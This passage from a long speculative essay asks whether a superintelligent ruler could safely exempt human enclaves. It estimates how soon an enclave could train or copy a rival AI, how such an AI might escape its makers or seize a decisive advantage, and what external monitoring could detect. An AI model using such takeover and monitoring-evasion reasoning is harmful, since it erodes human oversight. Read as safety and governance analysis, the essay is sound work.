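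The ruler can influence how many enclaves could build a rival AI, because it decides which communities to exempt and on what terms. A farming village, for example, would not add to that number. The enclaves' chances of producing a hostile AI are also unlikely to be independent, because enclaves would probably start from the same few published designs. A hundred enclaves with independent 1 per cent chances would have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one hostile AI. If they all used a single design with a 1 per cent chance of being hostile, the chance of getting any would fall to 1 per cent, but a hundred hostile AIs might then appear together.

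The good AIs in Yudkowsky's sequence do nothing to correct later ones. A ruler could study each failure and publish a design for a safe superintelligence, which an enclave could use without accepting anything else from the ruler. Some enclaves would distrust the design. The ruler might also have good reasons not to publish it, because it would probably help a careless reader build an unsafe superintelligence.

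The existence of a ruler weakens the third premise most. By Yudkowsky's account, the aggressor takes only those who are not behind the "impregnable defenses" of an existing superintelligence, and a ruler's defenses would protect almost everyone. The aggressor would destroy the enclave that built it and then any other enclave that had refused protection. Taken literally, the argument implies that enclaves have strong reason to fear one another, but that the rest of humanity has little reason to fear any of them.

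But that conclusion depends on the ruler's defences being "impregnable", and in the same passage he wrote that the contest between offence and defence at the limit of technology "could go either way". If the defences are only very good, the danger depends on how capable an enclave's AI could become.

### A thousand chips

A developer of advanced AI needs chips, electricity to run them, training data, and either ideas for designing a model or a copy of someone else's. Chips are the easiest of these to quantify. Researchers measure the arithmetic used to train a model in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that training Grok 4, a language model xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Newer models have since overtaken Grok 4, so it can serve as an example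 of an older frontier model that an enclave might try to match.

Suppose that the high-technology enclave owns 1,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia. Each can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a realistic training run gets about 40 per cent of that. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the enclave's yearly total is

1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

This is a fortieth of Grok 4's total, so the enclave would need forty years to repeat the training by the same methods. Electricity is a smaller obstacle. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so the thousand chips need 0.7 megawatts before cooling and other equipment, which one large wind turbine could supply on average. To finish in one year, the enclave would need 40,000 chips and 28 megawatts.

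The low-technology enclave has far too little computing power for this. Yudkowsky put the power of a single computer chip in March 2001 at around a billion operations a second. A village with 500 such chips would need about 32 million years to do the required computation.

However, the figure of 1,000 chips is only an assumption, and it could be far too low if the ruler is generous. At the share that the Sysop scenario gives each person who uploads, 50,000 colonists would own nearly three times the mass of the Earth. Yudkowsky also took seriously the idea that advanced technology could reproduce things at arbitrarily high speeds. A colony that could turn its own matter into chips would get from 1,000 to 40,000 in between five and six doublings. Yudkowsky's scenario avoids this problem because people control their matter through the Sysop's interface, but an exempt colony refuses that interface.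 What the colony may own and manufacture therefore matters at least as much as the number of chips it has when it leaves.

### How fast the requirement falls

Forty years is also too long if the enclave can use better methods than xAI did. Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to have matched it for a tenth of the price, according to Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor r every year, a one-year run on the enclave's chips becomes sufficient after

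ln 40 / ln r years

The run itself then takes another year.

The usual value of r is about 3. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. Across that interval alone, the enclave's wait would vary from 2.2 to 6.2 years.

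Later estimates disagree even more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 standard tests into a single scale of capability. It found efficiency gains higher than the earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them, and r = 6 is a reasonable value for this faster rate. In December 2025 the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggested that r might be around 60 for catching up with a capability that already exists. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) produced a much lower estimate of about 2.1.

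| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Basis | Wait until a one-year run is enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | No new ideas reach the enclave | Never |
| 2.1 times | Gundlach and colleagues | 5.0 years |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues in 2024, rounded | 3.4 years |
| 6 times | A faster rate, for illustration | 2.1 years |
| 60 times | The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's team | 0.9 years |

The wait varies less than the rates do because it depends on the logarithm of r. A twentyfold increase in the rate, from 3 to 60, shortens the wait by less than a factor of four. Under any of the four positive rates, an enclave that keeps up with the field could begin a sufficient run within about five years.

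These numbers are still uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that relaxing some of the assumptions behind such estimates could change them by nearly a factor of ten. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that several published rates are similar, with halving times of six to eight months, but that some measure the cost of training a model and another the cost of running one. It attributes most of the savings in running costs to distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. An isolated enclave would have no newer and larger model to imitate, so a rate that includes distillation would overstate its progress.

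### Where the ideas would come from

All the positive rates come from a research field in which many laboratories try things and copy what works. The colony's 1,000 chips become more productive only if its engineers learn of the improvements or find them for themselves.

Outsiders already have difficulty learning how leading AI systems are built. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. They expect advances made inside leading companies to spread mainly through leaks, employees who change jobs, and other people having the same idea. An enclave that admits no newcomers could not recruit those employees. Under a superintelligent ruler, there may also be no human research field left to learn from. The ruler might make most of the discoveries and could then decide how much to publish.

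The colony could do its own research, but Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to expect slow progress. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade to measure how much computing each one saved. At that scale, the innovations they tested reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of ten in total. Adding other people's estimates for the rest still gave less than a factor of 100, whereas the 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues had implied a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gap to innovations that save more in larger training runs, mainly the switch from the LSTM, an older neural network design, to the Transformer, which today's language models use. When they extrapolated their results to the large runs of 2023, the total saving rose to a factor of about 3,360, which gives the rate of 2.1 times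 a year.

They conclude that new algorithms have helped developers with large computers far more than those with small ones. This is another reason not to worry about the village. If r were 3 at every scale, the village's 500 old chips could match Grok 4 after about sixteen years, which is hard to believe.

The colony, by contrast, has 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP a year, about a thousand times the compute of the 2023 run that Gundlach and colleagues took as their reference, so it could benefit from everything the field had discovered by then. It would have difficulty making the next discovery, because an innovation that gives large gains only at great scale looks modest in a small experiment, and a laboratory without the compute for the large experiment may discard it.

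They also show that the measured rate depends on the starting point. The same imagined series of models improves by 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all against ordinary Transformers. The colony already has Transformers when it leaves and cannot gain from inventing them again, so a historical average that includes that gain may well overstate how fast the colony would progress.

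A colony could take data with it more easily than talent. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the model designs and training texts of 2019 with those of the mid-2020s. Taken at face value, their result implies that most of the progress between 2019 and 2024 came from better collection and filtering of text, and much less from model design. If so, a colony that copied a good dataset before leaving would take much of that progress with it.

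New data would be a greater problem. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) discusses the objection that automating the economy requires millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It predicts that such shortages will slow AI progress but not stop it. The shortage would be worse in a colony of 50,000 people, which has fewer kinds of work to record than the world does. But it would be much less of an obstacle to an AI that is good at one dangerous thing than to one that is supposed to replace every worker.

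The colony might also make up for its shortage of researchers by using AI to do the research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes algorithmic progress as largely ordinary research and engineering, which AI may automate relatively early, and warns that progress could then become even faster. This might offset a colony's isolation if it already had a capable AI.

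### Leaving with a copy

An enclave could easily own a rival AI by taking along an open-weight model. The developer of such a model has published its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can copy the model and run it. The enclave would not need to repeat the training, so the forty-year calculation would not apply. It would need only enough chips to run the copy and perhaps to retrain it a little.

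In May 2026 Epoch AI put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. *Rosetta Stone*, by Ho and colleagues, relates its scale of model capability to the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long those tasks take a person. By that estimate, the length of tasks that leading models can handle had been growing about 7.6-fold each year. Four months of growth at that rate is roughly a doubling, so a departing community would have a model that handles tasks about half as long as the best closed model can. The community would be at a disadvantage, but its model would not be harmless.

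The date of departure therefore matters a great deal. A community that left in 2019 could have taken GPT-2, which could write a plausible paragraph. One that left in 2026 could take a model capable of serious programming. If developers were still publishing weights when AI reached or passed human ability in research, a community that left just afterwards could take models able to do its research. The four months might also matter much more by then, since AI that improves itself could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in that time.

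The ruler can decide whether anyone publishes new model weights after it takes control, but it cannot easily recall weights that have already spread. Pilz and colleagues write that publishing a model's weights spreads its capabilities immediately and irreversibly. They add that competitors, states and large terrorist groups may steal weights that the developer never meant to publish. The ruler should therefore assume that any community that leaves after a model has spread has a copy, whatever the community declares at the border.

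Yudkowsky's scenario partly avoids this problem because the takeover is sudden. In a slower transition, communities might leave over several years, each with better AI models than the last. A ruler that offered them all identical terms would be too strict with the first or too lenient with the last.

### Catching up with a ruler that has moved on

An enclave that matches Grok 4 after several years has matched a system from 2025, and the ruler has had the same years to improve. If the tasks that leading systems can handle kept growing 7.6 times longer each year, they would be about a thousand times longer after the 3.4 years that the enclave spends waiting. Ho and colleagues call their own extrapolations naive, and nobody can place a superintelligence on a scale built from school-style tests and programming problems, but it is clear enough that the ruler's lead would grow.

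Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can reach a given level of performance over time. The performance effect is that a given budget buys higher performance, including for those who were already ahead. In their example, a rich developer is the first to train a model with a new "Capability X". A moderately funded developer follows, and eventually an individual does too, but by then the other two have better models. An enclave would get the access effect at best, while a ruler would get the performance effect on a far larger budget.

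The ruler's lead can shrink if performance has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which has been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so any developer can now catch up with the leaders. If intelligence or weapons technology has a similar limit, the ruler would reach it first and a determined enclave might reach it centuries later. The ruler would still have far more resources. Pilz and colleagues point out that even near a ceiling, a developer with more chips can run many more copies of its model.

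To take control from the ruler, a rival would need what Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world completely. A singleton already has one by definition. Bostrom also lists abilities that would help an AI take over, including strategy, hacking, manipulating people, inventing technology and improving its own intelligence. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, he counts such an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. For an enclave's AI, the rest of civilization includes the ruler, so an AI that could easily overpower today's governments might have no superpowers there.

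*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, supports the view that an established ruler would be very hard to dislodge. They argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, would make possible institutions that pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Software can store a detailed description of the goals and use error correction to keep it intact, and an institution staffed by AI need not lose its purpose when one generation replaces another. Fehlinger's old worry was that a Sysop might drift as it kept improving itself. If the paper's argument is right, a Sysop could preserve its original aims very reliably, whether good or bad.

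But the longest of these lifetimes would require the world's main economic and military powers to give the institution enough power to defend itself against outside threats, and a ruler that exempts enclaves chooses to leave one possible source of such threats in place. The same methods could also allow a hostile AI to preserve its aims reliably, so that it would not have to attack while it was weak. An enclave that began with a millionth of the ruler's resources and grew 10 per cent a year faster would catch up after about 145 years. That is very short compared with the millions of years that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such an institution could last.

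The ruler can prevent this by limiting how much territory and matter the enclave may use. An enclave confined to a valley in Oregon, for example, cannot keep growing for 145 years. The scenario is realistic mainly for colonies that can expand into space. Distance in space reduces the risk from an enclave's germs, but it might increase the risk from a rival AI.

### Harm without victory

A rival AI could kill many people without defeating the ruler. It would have to be more capable than the ruler to contest the ruler's control, and that becomes harder as the ruler improves. But it could harm bystanders if it were capable enough to get past whatever protects them. If nothing protects them, the capability needed to harm them stays fixed, and the access effect eventually brings the enclave up to that level.

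The two aims also differ in how useful a small lead is. Pilz and colleagues note that in zero-sum competition, where one side gains only what the other loses, even a marginally better AI can win most of the rewards. A struggle for control of the world is close to zero-sum, so the ruler's lead should be very valuable there. Poisoning a city is not that kind of contest, so although the ruler may have something far more advanced by the time the enclave acquires Capability X, this protects people only if it can stop the older capability. Pilz and colleagues expect a lead to help in computer security, where a better model can find and repair flaws before a weaker one exploits them. They are less hopeful about biology, because even a very good model of proteins might not quickly yield a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped design.

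Not every dangerous AI needs much training, either. Pilz and colleagues report that AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year. The colony's thousand chips could do that much computation in about four minutes. AlphaFold is a valuable scientific tool, not a weapon, and anyone who wanted to cause harm with a similar system would still need a laboratory and the practical skill that Aum Shinrikyo lacked. But limiting an enclave's chips could make it very hard to train a general superintelligence while doing almost nothing to prevent specialised systems like this one.

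An enclave might also build a dangerous AI without meaning any harm. Pilz and colleagues consider what happens if some kind of advanced AI turns out to be uncontrollable. The leading developers might recognise this and refuse to deploy it, but as training became cheaper, more people would be able to make one, until eventually somebody did. A ruler's good judgement would not prevent this any more than the developers' would. The ruler's existence shows that a superintelligence can be safe, but an enclave's engineers may not know how to make one safe, and they may have left because they did not want the ruler's advice.

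The risk that an enclave accidentally loses control of an AI depends on how many groups try to build one, how careful they are, and how capable their systems become before something goes wrong. The share of murderous people in the enclave hardly matters, so the high-technology enclave could have such an accident even if all its residents were decent. An AI that escaped their control would still have to get out of the enclave, find computers to run on, and resist a ruler with a large lead, so I expect it would be much more dangerous to the residents than to outsiders.

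The ruler would rarely be surprised by what such an AI could do, because it would have passed through the same level of capability earlier. Pilz and colleagues call the interval between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people a critical period for preparing defences. If an enclave needed years to catch up, the ruler would have that long to prepare. But the ruler could know for a decade that a thousand chips were enough to build something terrible and still not know whether anybody in the enclave had started building it.

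## What the ruler could stop from outside

The ruler may not need to know what the colony is building if it can stop anything harmful that comes out. It would watch from orbit and at the border, guard its own people, and leave the colony alone.

Such an external defence works against a given threat if

time to detect + time to respond < warning time

The time to detect is how long the ruler takes to notice and understand the first detectable sign, and the time to respond is how long it then needs to make the threat harmless. The Japanese police had more than four years of warning about Aum Shinrikyo, but they needed longer than that to understand the threat. A superintelligence would probably understand much sooner. With better sensors it could also detect fainter signs, which would lengthen the warning time. But a ruler that stays outside can detect only the signs that reach the outside,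 and some projects produce almost none.

### From data centres to vacuum collapse

A large data centre is slow to build and hard to hide. Every use of energy ends in waste heat, as *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) explains in a study of how technology warms a planet. Centauri Dreams' *Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies* points out that even efficient technology produces waste heat, because anyone who has used energy must then expel it or store it. The 40,000 chips that would let the colony match Grok 4 in a year draw 28 megawatts. If they were all in one building, it would be an obvious hot spot to an infrared satellite, and the ruler would have months to ask about the building, stop shipments of parts or disable it.

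The colony's original 1,000 chips draw only 0.7 megawatts, while the bodies of 50,000 colonists give off about 5 megawatts, so the colonists could probably hide the chips by spreading them among their houses. The ruler would also struggle to tell from heat what a computer is being used for, because one that trains a rival AI gets just as warm as one that forecasts the weather.

The ruler would have minutes instead of months to respond to a missile, but it can shoot the missile down. Satellites can detect a rocket's exhaust at launch, and an intercontinental flight takes about half an hour. A ruler with interceptors ready doesn't need to know where the missile was made. The ruler would have much less time if the enclave were next to a city, so it might want empty land between the two.

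A pathogen may give no sign until somebody falls ill, because a small laboratory produces little heat and much of its equipment has innocent uses. By then, an external defence can only limit the harm. Suppose that infections double every three days and the ruler notices the outbreak at 100 cases. A superintelligence's speed would help most here, since protecting everybody within three days instead of thirty would keep the outbreak to 200 cases instead of about 100,000. A germ that caused no symptoms for thirty days would be much worse, because for every person who had fallen ill, about 1,000 would already be infected. The ruler could detect outbreaks sooner by testing the air and sewage of its own cities for unfamiliar germs.

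Finally, some disasters might be unstoppable once they start. In December 2001 Jeff Bone, a critic of the Sysop on the futurist mailing list SL4, suggested that a local particle accelerator experiment might trigger the collapse of a metastable vacuum. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If a collision pushed one tiny region into a lower state, the change would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody could see it coming, because its light would arrive at practically the same moment. Bone admitted that most of the disasters on his list were probably pure fantasy, and cosmic rays have hit the Earth with far more energy than any accelerator has achieved without triggering such a collapse.

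Atkins said that in a no-win situation the Sysop would probably tell the people affected and let them decide what to do. Bone replied that warning them in time would take very detailed simulation, and that physics limits how accurate a simulation can be. But the ruler might not have to predict the collapse. The most powerful accelerators are kilometres long and take years to build, so it could stop the experiment during construction. An external defence fails against an unstoppable disaster only if the cause is small or looks harmless.

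### Waste heat from self-replicating machines

Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, calculated how much warning heat alone could give of "grey goo", an imagined disaster in which microscopic robots eat living things and use the carbon to copy themselves. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, Freitas (2000) estimated that the simplest such robot would need about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in about 100 seconds. If nothing slowed the copying, one robot's descendants could consume the biosphere in 7,600 seconds, or about two hours.

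Heat would slow them down. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of robots releases about 100 megajoules, a figure from the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler for designs that do not aim to save energy. The Earth radiates more heat as it gets warmer, but at any given temperature it can get rid of only so much. The shortest possible time for the last doubling of the robots, when they eat the remaining half of the biosphere, is therefore

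t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − S)

Here E is the heat that the last doubling releases, R is the Earth's radius, T is its surface temperature in kelvins, and S is the power it absorbs from the Sun. The emissivity ε measures how well the surface radiates, and Freitas set it at 0.97. The symbol σ is a physical constant. Faster robots heat the planet more and are easier to notice.

| Mean temperature of the Earth | Last doubling at 100 megajoules per kilogram | Last doubling at 0.1 megajoules per kilogram |
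|---|---|---|
| 12°C (4°C warmer than with no robots) | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 100°C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

Freitas assumed that climatologists would immediately notice about 4°C of warming. On his main assumption, robots that stayed below that level would need about 20 months to finish, which he thought was plenty of time to mount a defence. The last column shows how much this estimate depends on the robots wasting energy. Drexler thought that 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be possible in theory. Freitas knew of no design that came close, and noted that plants spend about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix. This is less reassuring about a colony with a capable AI than about human engineers in 2000.

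Freitas also studied robots that float in the air, live on carbon dioxide and sunlight, and eventually blot out the Sun. Instruments of the time could detect a 1 per cent loss of sunlight, which would come only about 3.5 hours before complete darkness. He suggested that improved dust monitors might detect the robots at less than a hundred-millionth of their final mass. Because the robots multiply so quickly, this millionfold gain in sensitivity would give only about 14 hours of warning at his growth rate.

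He proposed dropping fine nets from a million sites around the world. One sweep of the atmosphere would take about a day, and the sky would go dark before it was over. But the robots would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air, so the defenders could still prevent the worst harm. The same threat can therefore meet the warning-time condition for one harm but not for another.

Freitas found malicious designers harder to deal with than accidents. Their robots could multiply slowly and quietly, stop, and then all attack together. As a defence, he imagined about 100 billion monitoring robots in each human body, checking every cell once a day. The robots in each body would have a total volume of about a tenth of a cubic centimetre. Checking every plant and animal cell on Earth once a year would take about 1,000 cubic metres of such robots and 10 gigawatts of power.

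These monitors would not have to enter the enclave, but they would have to be almost everywhere else. An external defence can therefore intrude on the people who accepted the ruler instead of those who refused it. Many of them might agree to this, since they already trust the ruler with much more. Others might reasonably object to carrying robots in their blood so that a colony can have its privacy.

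Freitas's critics doubted that heat would give enough warning. Peter McCluskey argued that goo could destroy the biosphere without eating it, and could kill living things about ten times faster than the heat calculation allows. He also disliked the suggestion that detection is the hardest part, and gave AIDS and wildfires as comparable problems. A post of May 2000, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, objected that watching for temperature anomalies would fail if somebody scattered the seeds widely before they began to grow. Freitas recommended direct sampling of land, sea and air as well as constant infrared observation of the Earth's surface by satellite. He also called for an immediate moratorium on building self-replicating machines that forage for themselves. A later book, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, cites his work for the view that countermeasures are feasible but would take significant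 effort to develop and deploy.

### When both sides grow stronger

Freitas assumed that the defenders would have technology as good as the attackers'. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) analyzed whether equal progress helps the attacker or the defender in several kinds of conflict. They found that growth on both sides often helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

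Their simplest example is a search for flaws in software. Suppose a system has 100 flaws that nobody has found, and that an attacker and a defender each find some at random. The attacker can use only those that the defender has missed. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the expected number of usable flaws is

A × (100 − D) / 100

If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker can expect to have 9 it can use. The number rises to 25 if each side finds 50, then falls to 9 if each finds 90 and to zero if each finds all 100. Defending a border is similar. When both armies are small, the attacker can concentrate its troops on a weak point, but a large enough defending army leaves none.

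Garfinkel and Dafoe give conditions that together guarantee this pattern. They are that fully protecting any one point defeats an attack there, that a defender with enough resources can fully protect every point, that a defender with fewer resources has to leave gaps, and that an attacker can do real damage through one gap but none if there are no gaps.

They thought missile defence probably breaks the second condition, because very large numbers of interceptors would interfere with each other. In the standard model they use, each interceptor has an independent chance P of destroying its target, and the defender fires k interceptors at each missile. The share of missiles that get through is (1 − P)^k. If P is 90 per cent and k is three, one missile in 1,000 gets through, so about ten missiles would probably land in an attack of 10,000. If both sides double their arsenals, twice as many land.

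That result holds the ratio between the two sides fixed, but a ruler could have thousands of times an enclave's resources. If interceptors fail independently, using ten per missile would let only one missile in ten billion through, so even the case that looked worst for the defender becomes easy. But if there were a 1 per cent chance that one trick could fool every interceptor, building more would never bring the risk below 1 per cent.

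In software, too, the ruler could find nearly all the flaws before an enclave had found many. If the ruler had found 99 out of 100, an enclave that had found ten could expect an average of only 0.1 of them to still be usable. A defender much stronger than the attacker therefore does better than the original model implies, but only where full protection is possible. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens to future work. With pathogens, the points to protect are people's bodies. The ruler would certainly have the resources to reach everyone, but that wouldn't help against a disease for which it had no vaccine, filter or cure. No amount of spending would protect anyone from vacuum collapse.

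### Buterin's case for defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks people can make full protection much more common by working on it deliberately. He calls his programme d/acc, for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) says people should speed up technology in general, but especially technology that makes it easier to defend than to cause harm. His examples include open-source vaccines and cleaner indoor air. According to Bitcoinist, a cryptocurrency news site, he thinks an AI might take over by breaking into computers, releasing an engineered plague or turning people against one another. He wants a separate kind of defence against each.

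Buterin took this further in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027 and may have wiped out humanity by 2030. He found it implausible that a world with such technology would lack a wearable device that could make and inject treatments in real time, even against arbitrary infections. In the LessWrong discussion *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo replied that he would agree if an aligned superintelligence were competing with the misaligned ones, but asked what would happen if there were no aligned one. Another commenter added that misaligned AIs could fail to produce the defences, or could produce bad ones.

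Neither objection holds under a benevolent ruler, because an aligned superintelligence would be designing the defences. If the wearable device is possible, the ruler is probably the most likely to build it. The ruler could shorten the response to a new plague from months to hours, which would let it block many pathogens from outside. But nobody knows whether such a device is possible, and it would have to work against germs that another AI had designed to defeat it.

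Buterin's political ideas apply less well to a superintelligent ruler than his technical ones do. He wants defences that spread power, and he compares them to democratic Switzerland or the nearly anarchic highlands of Zomia in Southeast Asia, rather than to a feudal lord's castle. A ruler that made every vaccine and ran every air filter would hold power like the lord's. It could partly avoid this by publishing designs that people can check and build themselves, so that an enclave could use an air filter without letting the ruler in. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), he discusses the related idea of "sanctuary technology", which means systems that provide safety without taking away people's freedom.

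Vitalik Buterin does not expect defence to be enough in every case. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article* (2025), he also proposed legal liability for AI developers and users, and a worldwide "soft pause" that could cut the available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent. This would leave the colony with 10 to 100 of its 1,000 chips, so repeating Grok 4's training would take 400 to 4,000 years instead of forty. If the pause worked through a switch in the chips themselves, it would be an effective safeguard but not an external one, because the ruler would have some control over every computer in the enclave.

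### Threats that a ruler cannot recognise

All of these defences assume that the ruler can tell when something is dangerous. When Sandberg criticised the Sysop in August 2001, he thought there were probably "undecidable threats", which no finite amount of computing could show to be dangerous or safe. A Sysop would then have to confine everyone to a limited range of activities or let some risks through. It might even run into such a threat itself while looking for others.

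Atkins replied the same day and asked for an example. He thought the Sysop could simulate anything it came across to see what the thing did, unless the thing was bigger than the Sysop. If the Sysop met something it could not handle, it would warn everyone it could.

Sandberg had the better case on the mathematics. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop, and the same reasoning applies to whether it will ever do a particular harmful thing. Simulation does not avoid this, since running a program for a year shows only what it does in that year. A real computer has finite memory, so in theory an observer could check every state it might reach, but even 300 bits have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

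But Turing's proof only rules out a method that works for every program. The ruler could still prove that many particular programs are safe and forbid the rest. Atkins's Sysop could do that because it runs underneath everything. A ruler that stays outside an enclave has no copy of the enclave's programs to simulate and cannot forbid them. Atkins's answer is therefore a fairly good defence of a ruler that is everywhere, but it does little to defend one that has agreed to stay out of enclaves.

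Sandberg also claimed that the ruler must grow with the society it monitors. An all-knowing ruler would have to handle about as much information as everyone else combined, and to stay ahead it would have to become more complex whenever something in the society did. Either the ruler would limit growth, or society would end up inside an ever larger system that spent most of its resources on watching itself. Atkins answered that the Sysop needed only to be as intelligent as the most complex single entity. It could store what it had learned about each new thing and send copies of itself to different places, so it would be a fairly stable overhead, like electricity or government today.

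Neither of them offered a number. The following May, Eugen Leitl recommended a rough calculation of the resources needed to run a Sysop, and warned that even short-range decisions would require it to sample many possible futures with very detailed models of people. If it sampled 1,000 futures for each person, and each one took as much computing as the person's own mind, modelling all of humanity would take 1,000 times the computing power of all human minds, which supports Sandberg. But a colony of 50,000 is one 160,000th of humanity, so modelling it the same way would take only about 0.6 per cent of the computing power of all human minds. The computing power required is therefore not a good reason to ignore a few enclaves, unless their inhabitants expand their minds far beyond human size. The ruler is more likely to lack information from inside the enclaves than the computing power to analyse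 it.

### Enclaves in space

Information also takes time to travel. Mars is between about 3 and 22 light minutes away, a delay that would hardly matter to a ruler with interceptors nearby. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is about 4.2 light years away. A ruler on Earth would learn of a dangerous project there 4.2 years after it began, and a radio order would take as long to arrive, for a total of about 8.5 years. If the response required a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, the total would be about 47 years.

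The same distance protects the Earth, because a weapon has to cross it. A weapon travelling at a tenth of the speed of light needs about 42 years, and the light from its launch arrives 38 years before it does. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, the warning shrinks to about 16 days. A kilogram at that speed carries as much energy as 130 million tonnes of TNT. Anything that spreads at the speed of light, such as a vacuum collapse, gives no warning.

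These figures also depend on somebody noticing the launch. Centauri Dreams says that astronomers could probably detect a civilization that used as much energy as a star puts out. Accelerating that one-kilogram weapon over a day would take about six trillion watts, roughly one sixty-trillionth of the Sun's output, so the ruler would need sensors much closer to the colony. Their reports would still take more than four years to arrive.

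Atkins suggested that a Sysop could send copies of itself to other places, which would solve this because a copy next to the colony could see and respond within seconds. But the colonists would have travelled for decades to get away from the ruler, only to find a copy of it there when they arrived. The ruler at home would also have to trust the copy, since correcting any mistake it made would take at least 8.5 years.

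A ruler that lets one such colony leave may in effect be letting many leave, because the colony could found others. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) reviews and supports the argument that a spacefaring civilization should fill its galaxy in a short time compared with the age of the universe. The settlements would keep getting further away, and a ruler that changed its mind would have to overtake the front of the expansion. Exempting a starship is therefore close to permanent, unlike exempting a valley in Oregon, which the ruler could reconsider later.

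### The threats that remain

An external defence can deal with armies, missiles and large factories, and with the common ways of breaking into computers. On Earth it fails mainly against small projects that go unnoticed until they are finished. The most serious threat of this kind is a pathogen for which the ruler has no ready defence, since a member of the apocalyptic residual could make one in a building that looks like a clinic. Robots that multiply slowly before they attack would pose a similar threat, if anybody can build them.

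An AI running on a few hundred hidden chips is another such danger. It could design such a pathogen, or influence people outside the enclave by talking to them. The ruler could cut the colony's communications, but then it would be blockading the colonists instead of leaving them alone. A small laboratory might also cause an accident that nobody could stop, although nobody has shown that this can happen. For colonies around other stars, even large projects are a danger of this kind, because the ruler cannot get there in time to stop them. In all these cases, the ruler has to accept the risk or override the colonists' refusal.

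## When the risk would justify overriding a refusal

The argument for overriding an enclave's refusal has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody may expose other people to a grave risk without their consent.
2. An exempt enclave exposes outsiders to such a risk.
3. Nothing less intrusive than override would remove the risk.
4. The ruler may therefore override the enclave's refusal.

Bostrom makes a version of this argument about states. He imagines a biological technology with which one malicious person could start a pandemic that kills billions. Every state would then have to watch and control its citizens continuously, or find some other way to prevent misuse almost perfectly. A state might decline because it values personal freedom or because its constitution guarantees privacy. Bostrom calls such a state "a delinquent member of the international community", however well it governs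 in other respects. He compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, but says it would endanger everyone else far more.

His conclusion is milder than the comparison suggests. He writes that other states would have "ground for complaint", which is less than a right to invade, and he does not say whether the world should have such surveillance overall. He also lets a state choose its own methods as long as they work, so an enclave that policed its laboratories well enough would not be delinquent. It would still have to prove this to outsiders, which is hard without letting them in.

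The first premise is also too broad unless "grave" excludes many risks. Every driver exposes strangers to some risk without asking them. Robert Nozick discussed a similar case in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where a few "independents" refuse to join the protection agency that everyone around them has joined. He argued that the agency may forbid them to use enforcement methods that endanger its clients, but must compensate them for the disadvantage. By the same reasoning, a ruler that closed a colony's laboratory would have to compensate the colonists, for example with the medicines they could no longer make.

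The colonists also bear a risk they did not consent to, because a ruler with overwhelming power might one day go wrong. The ruler therefore can't justify overriding their refusal just by showing that the colony puts others at risk. It has to compare the size of the risks on both sides and the burden of reducing them.

### Acting before anyone has done wrong

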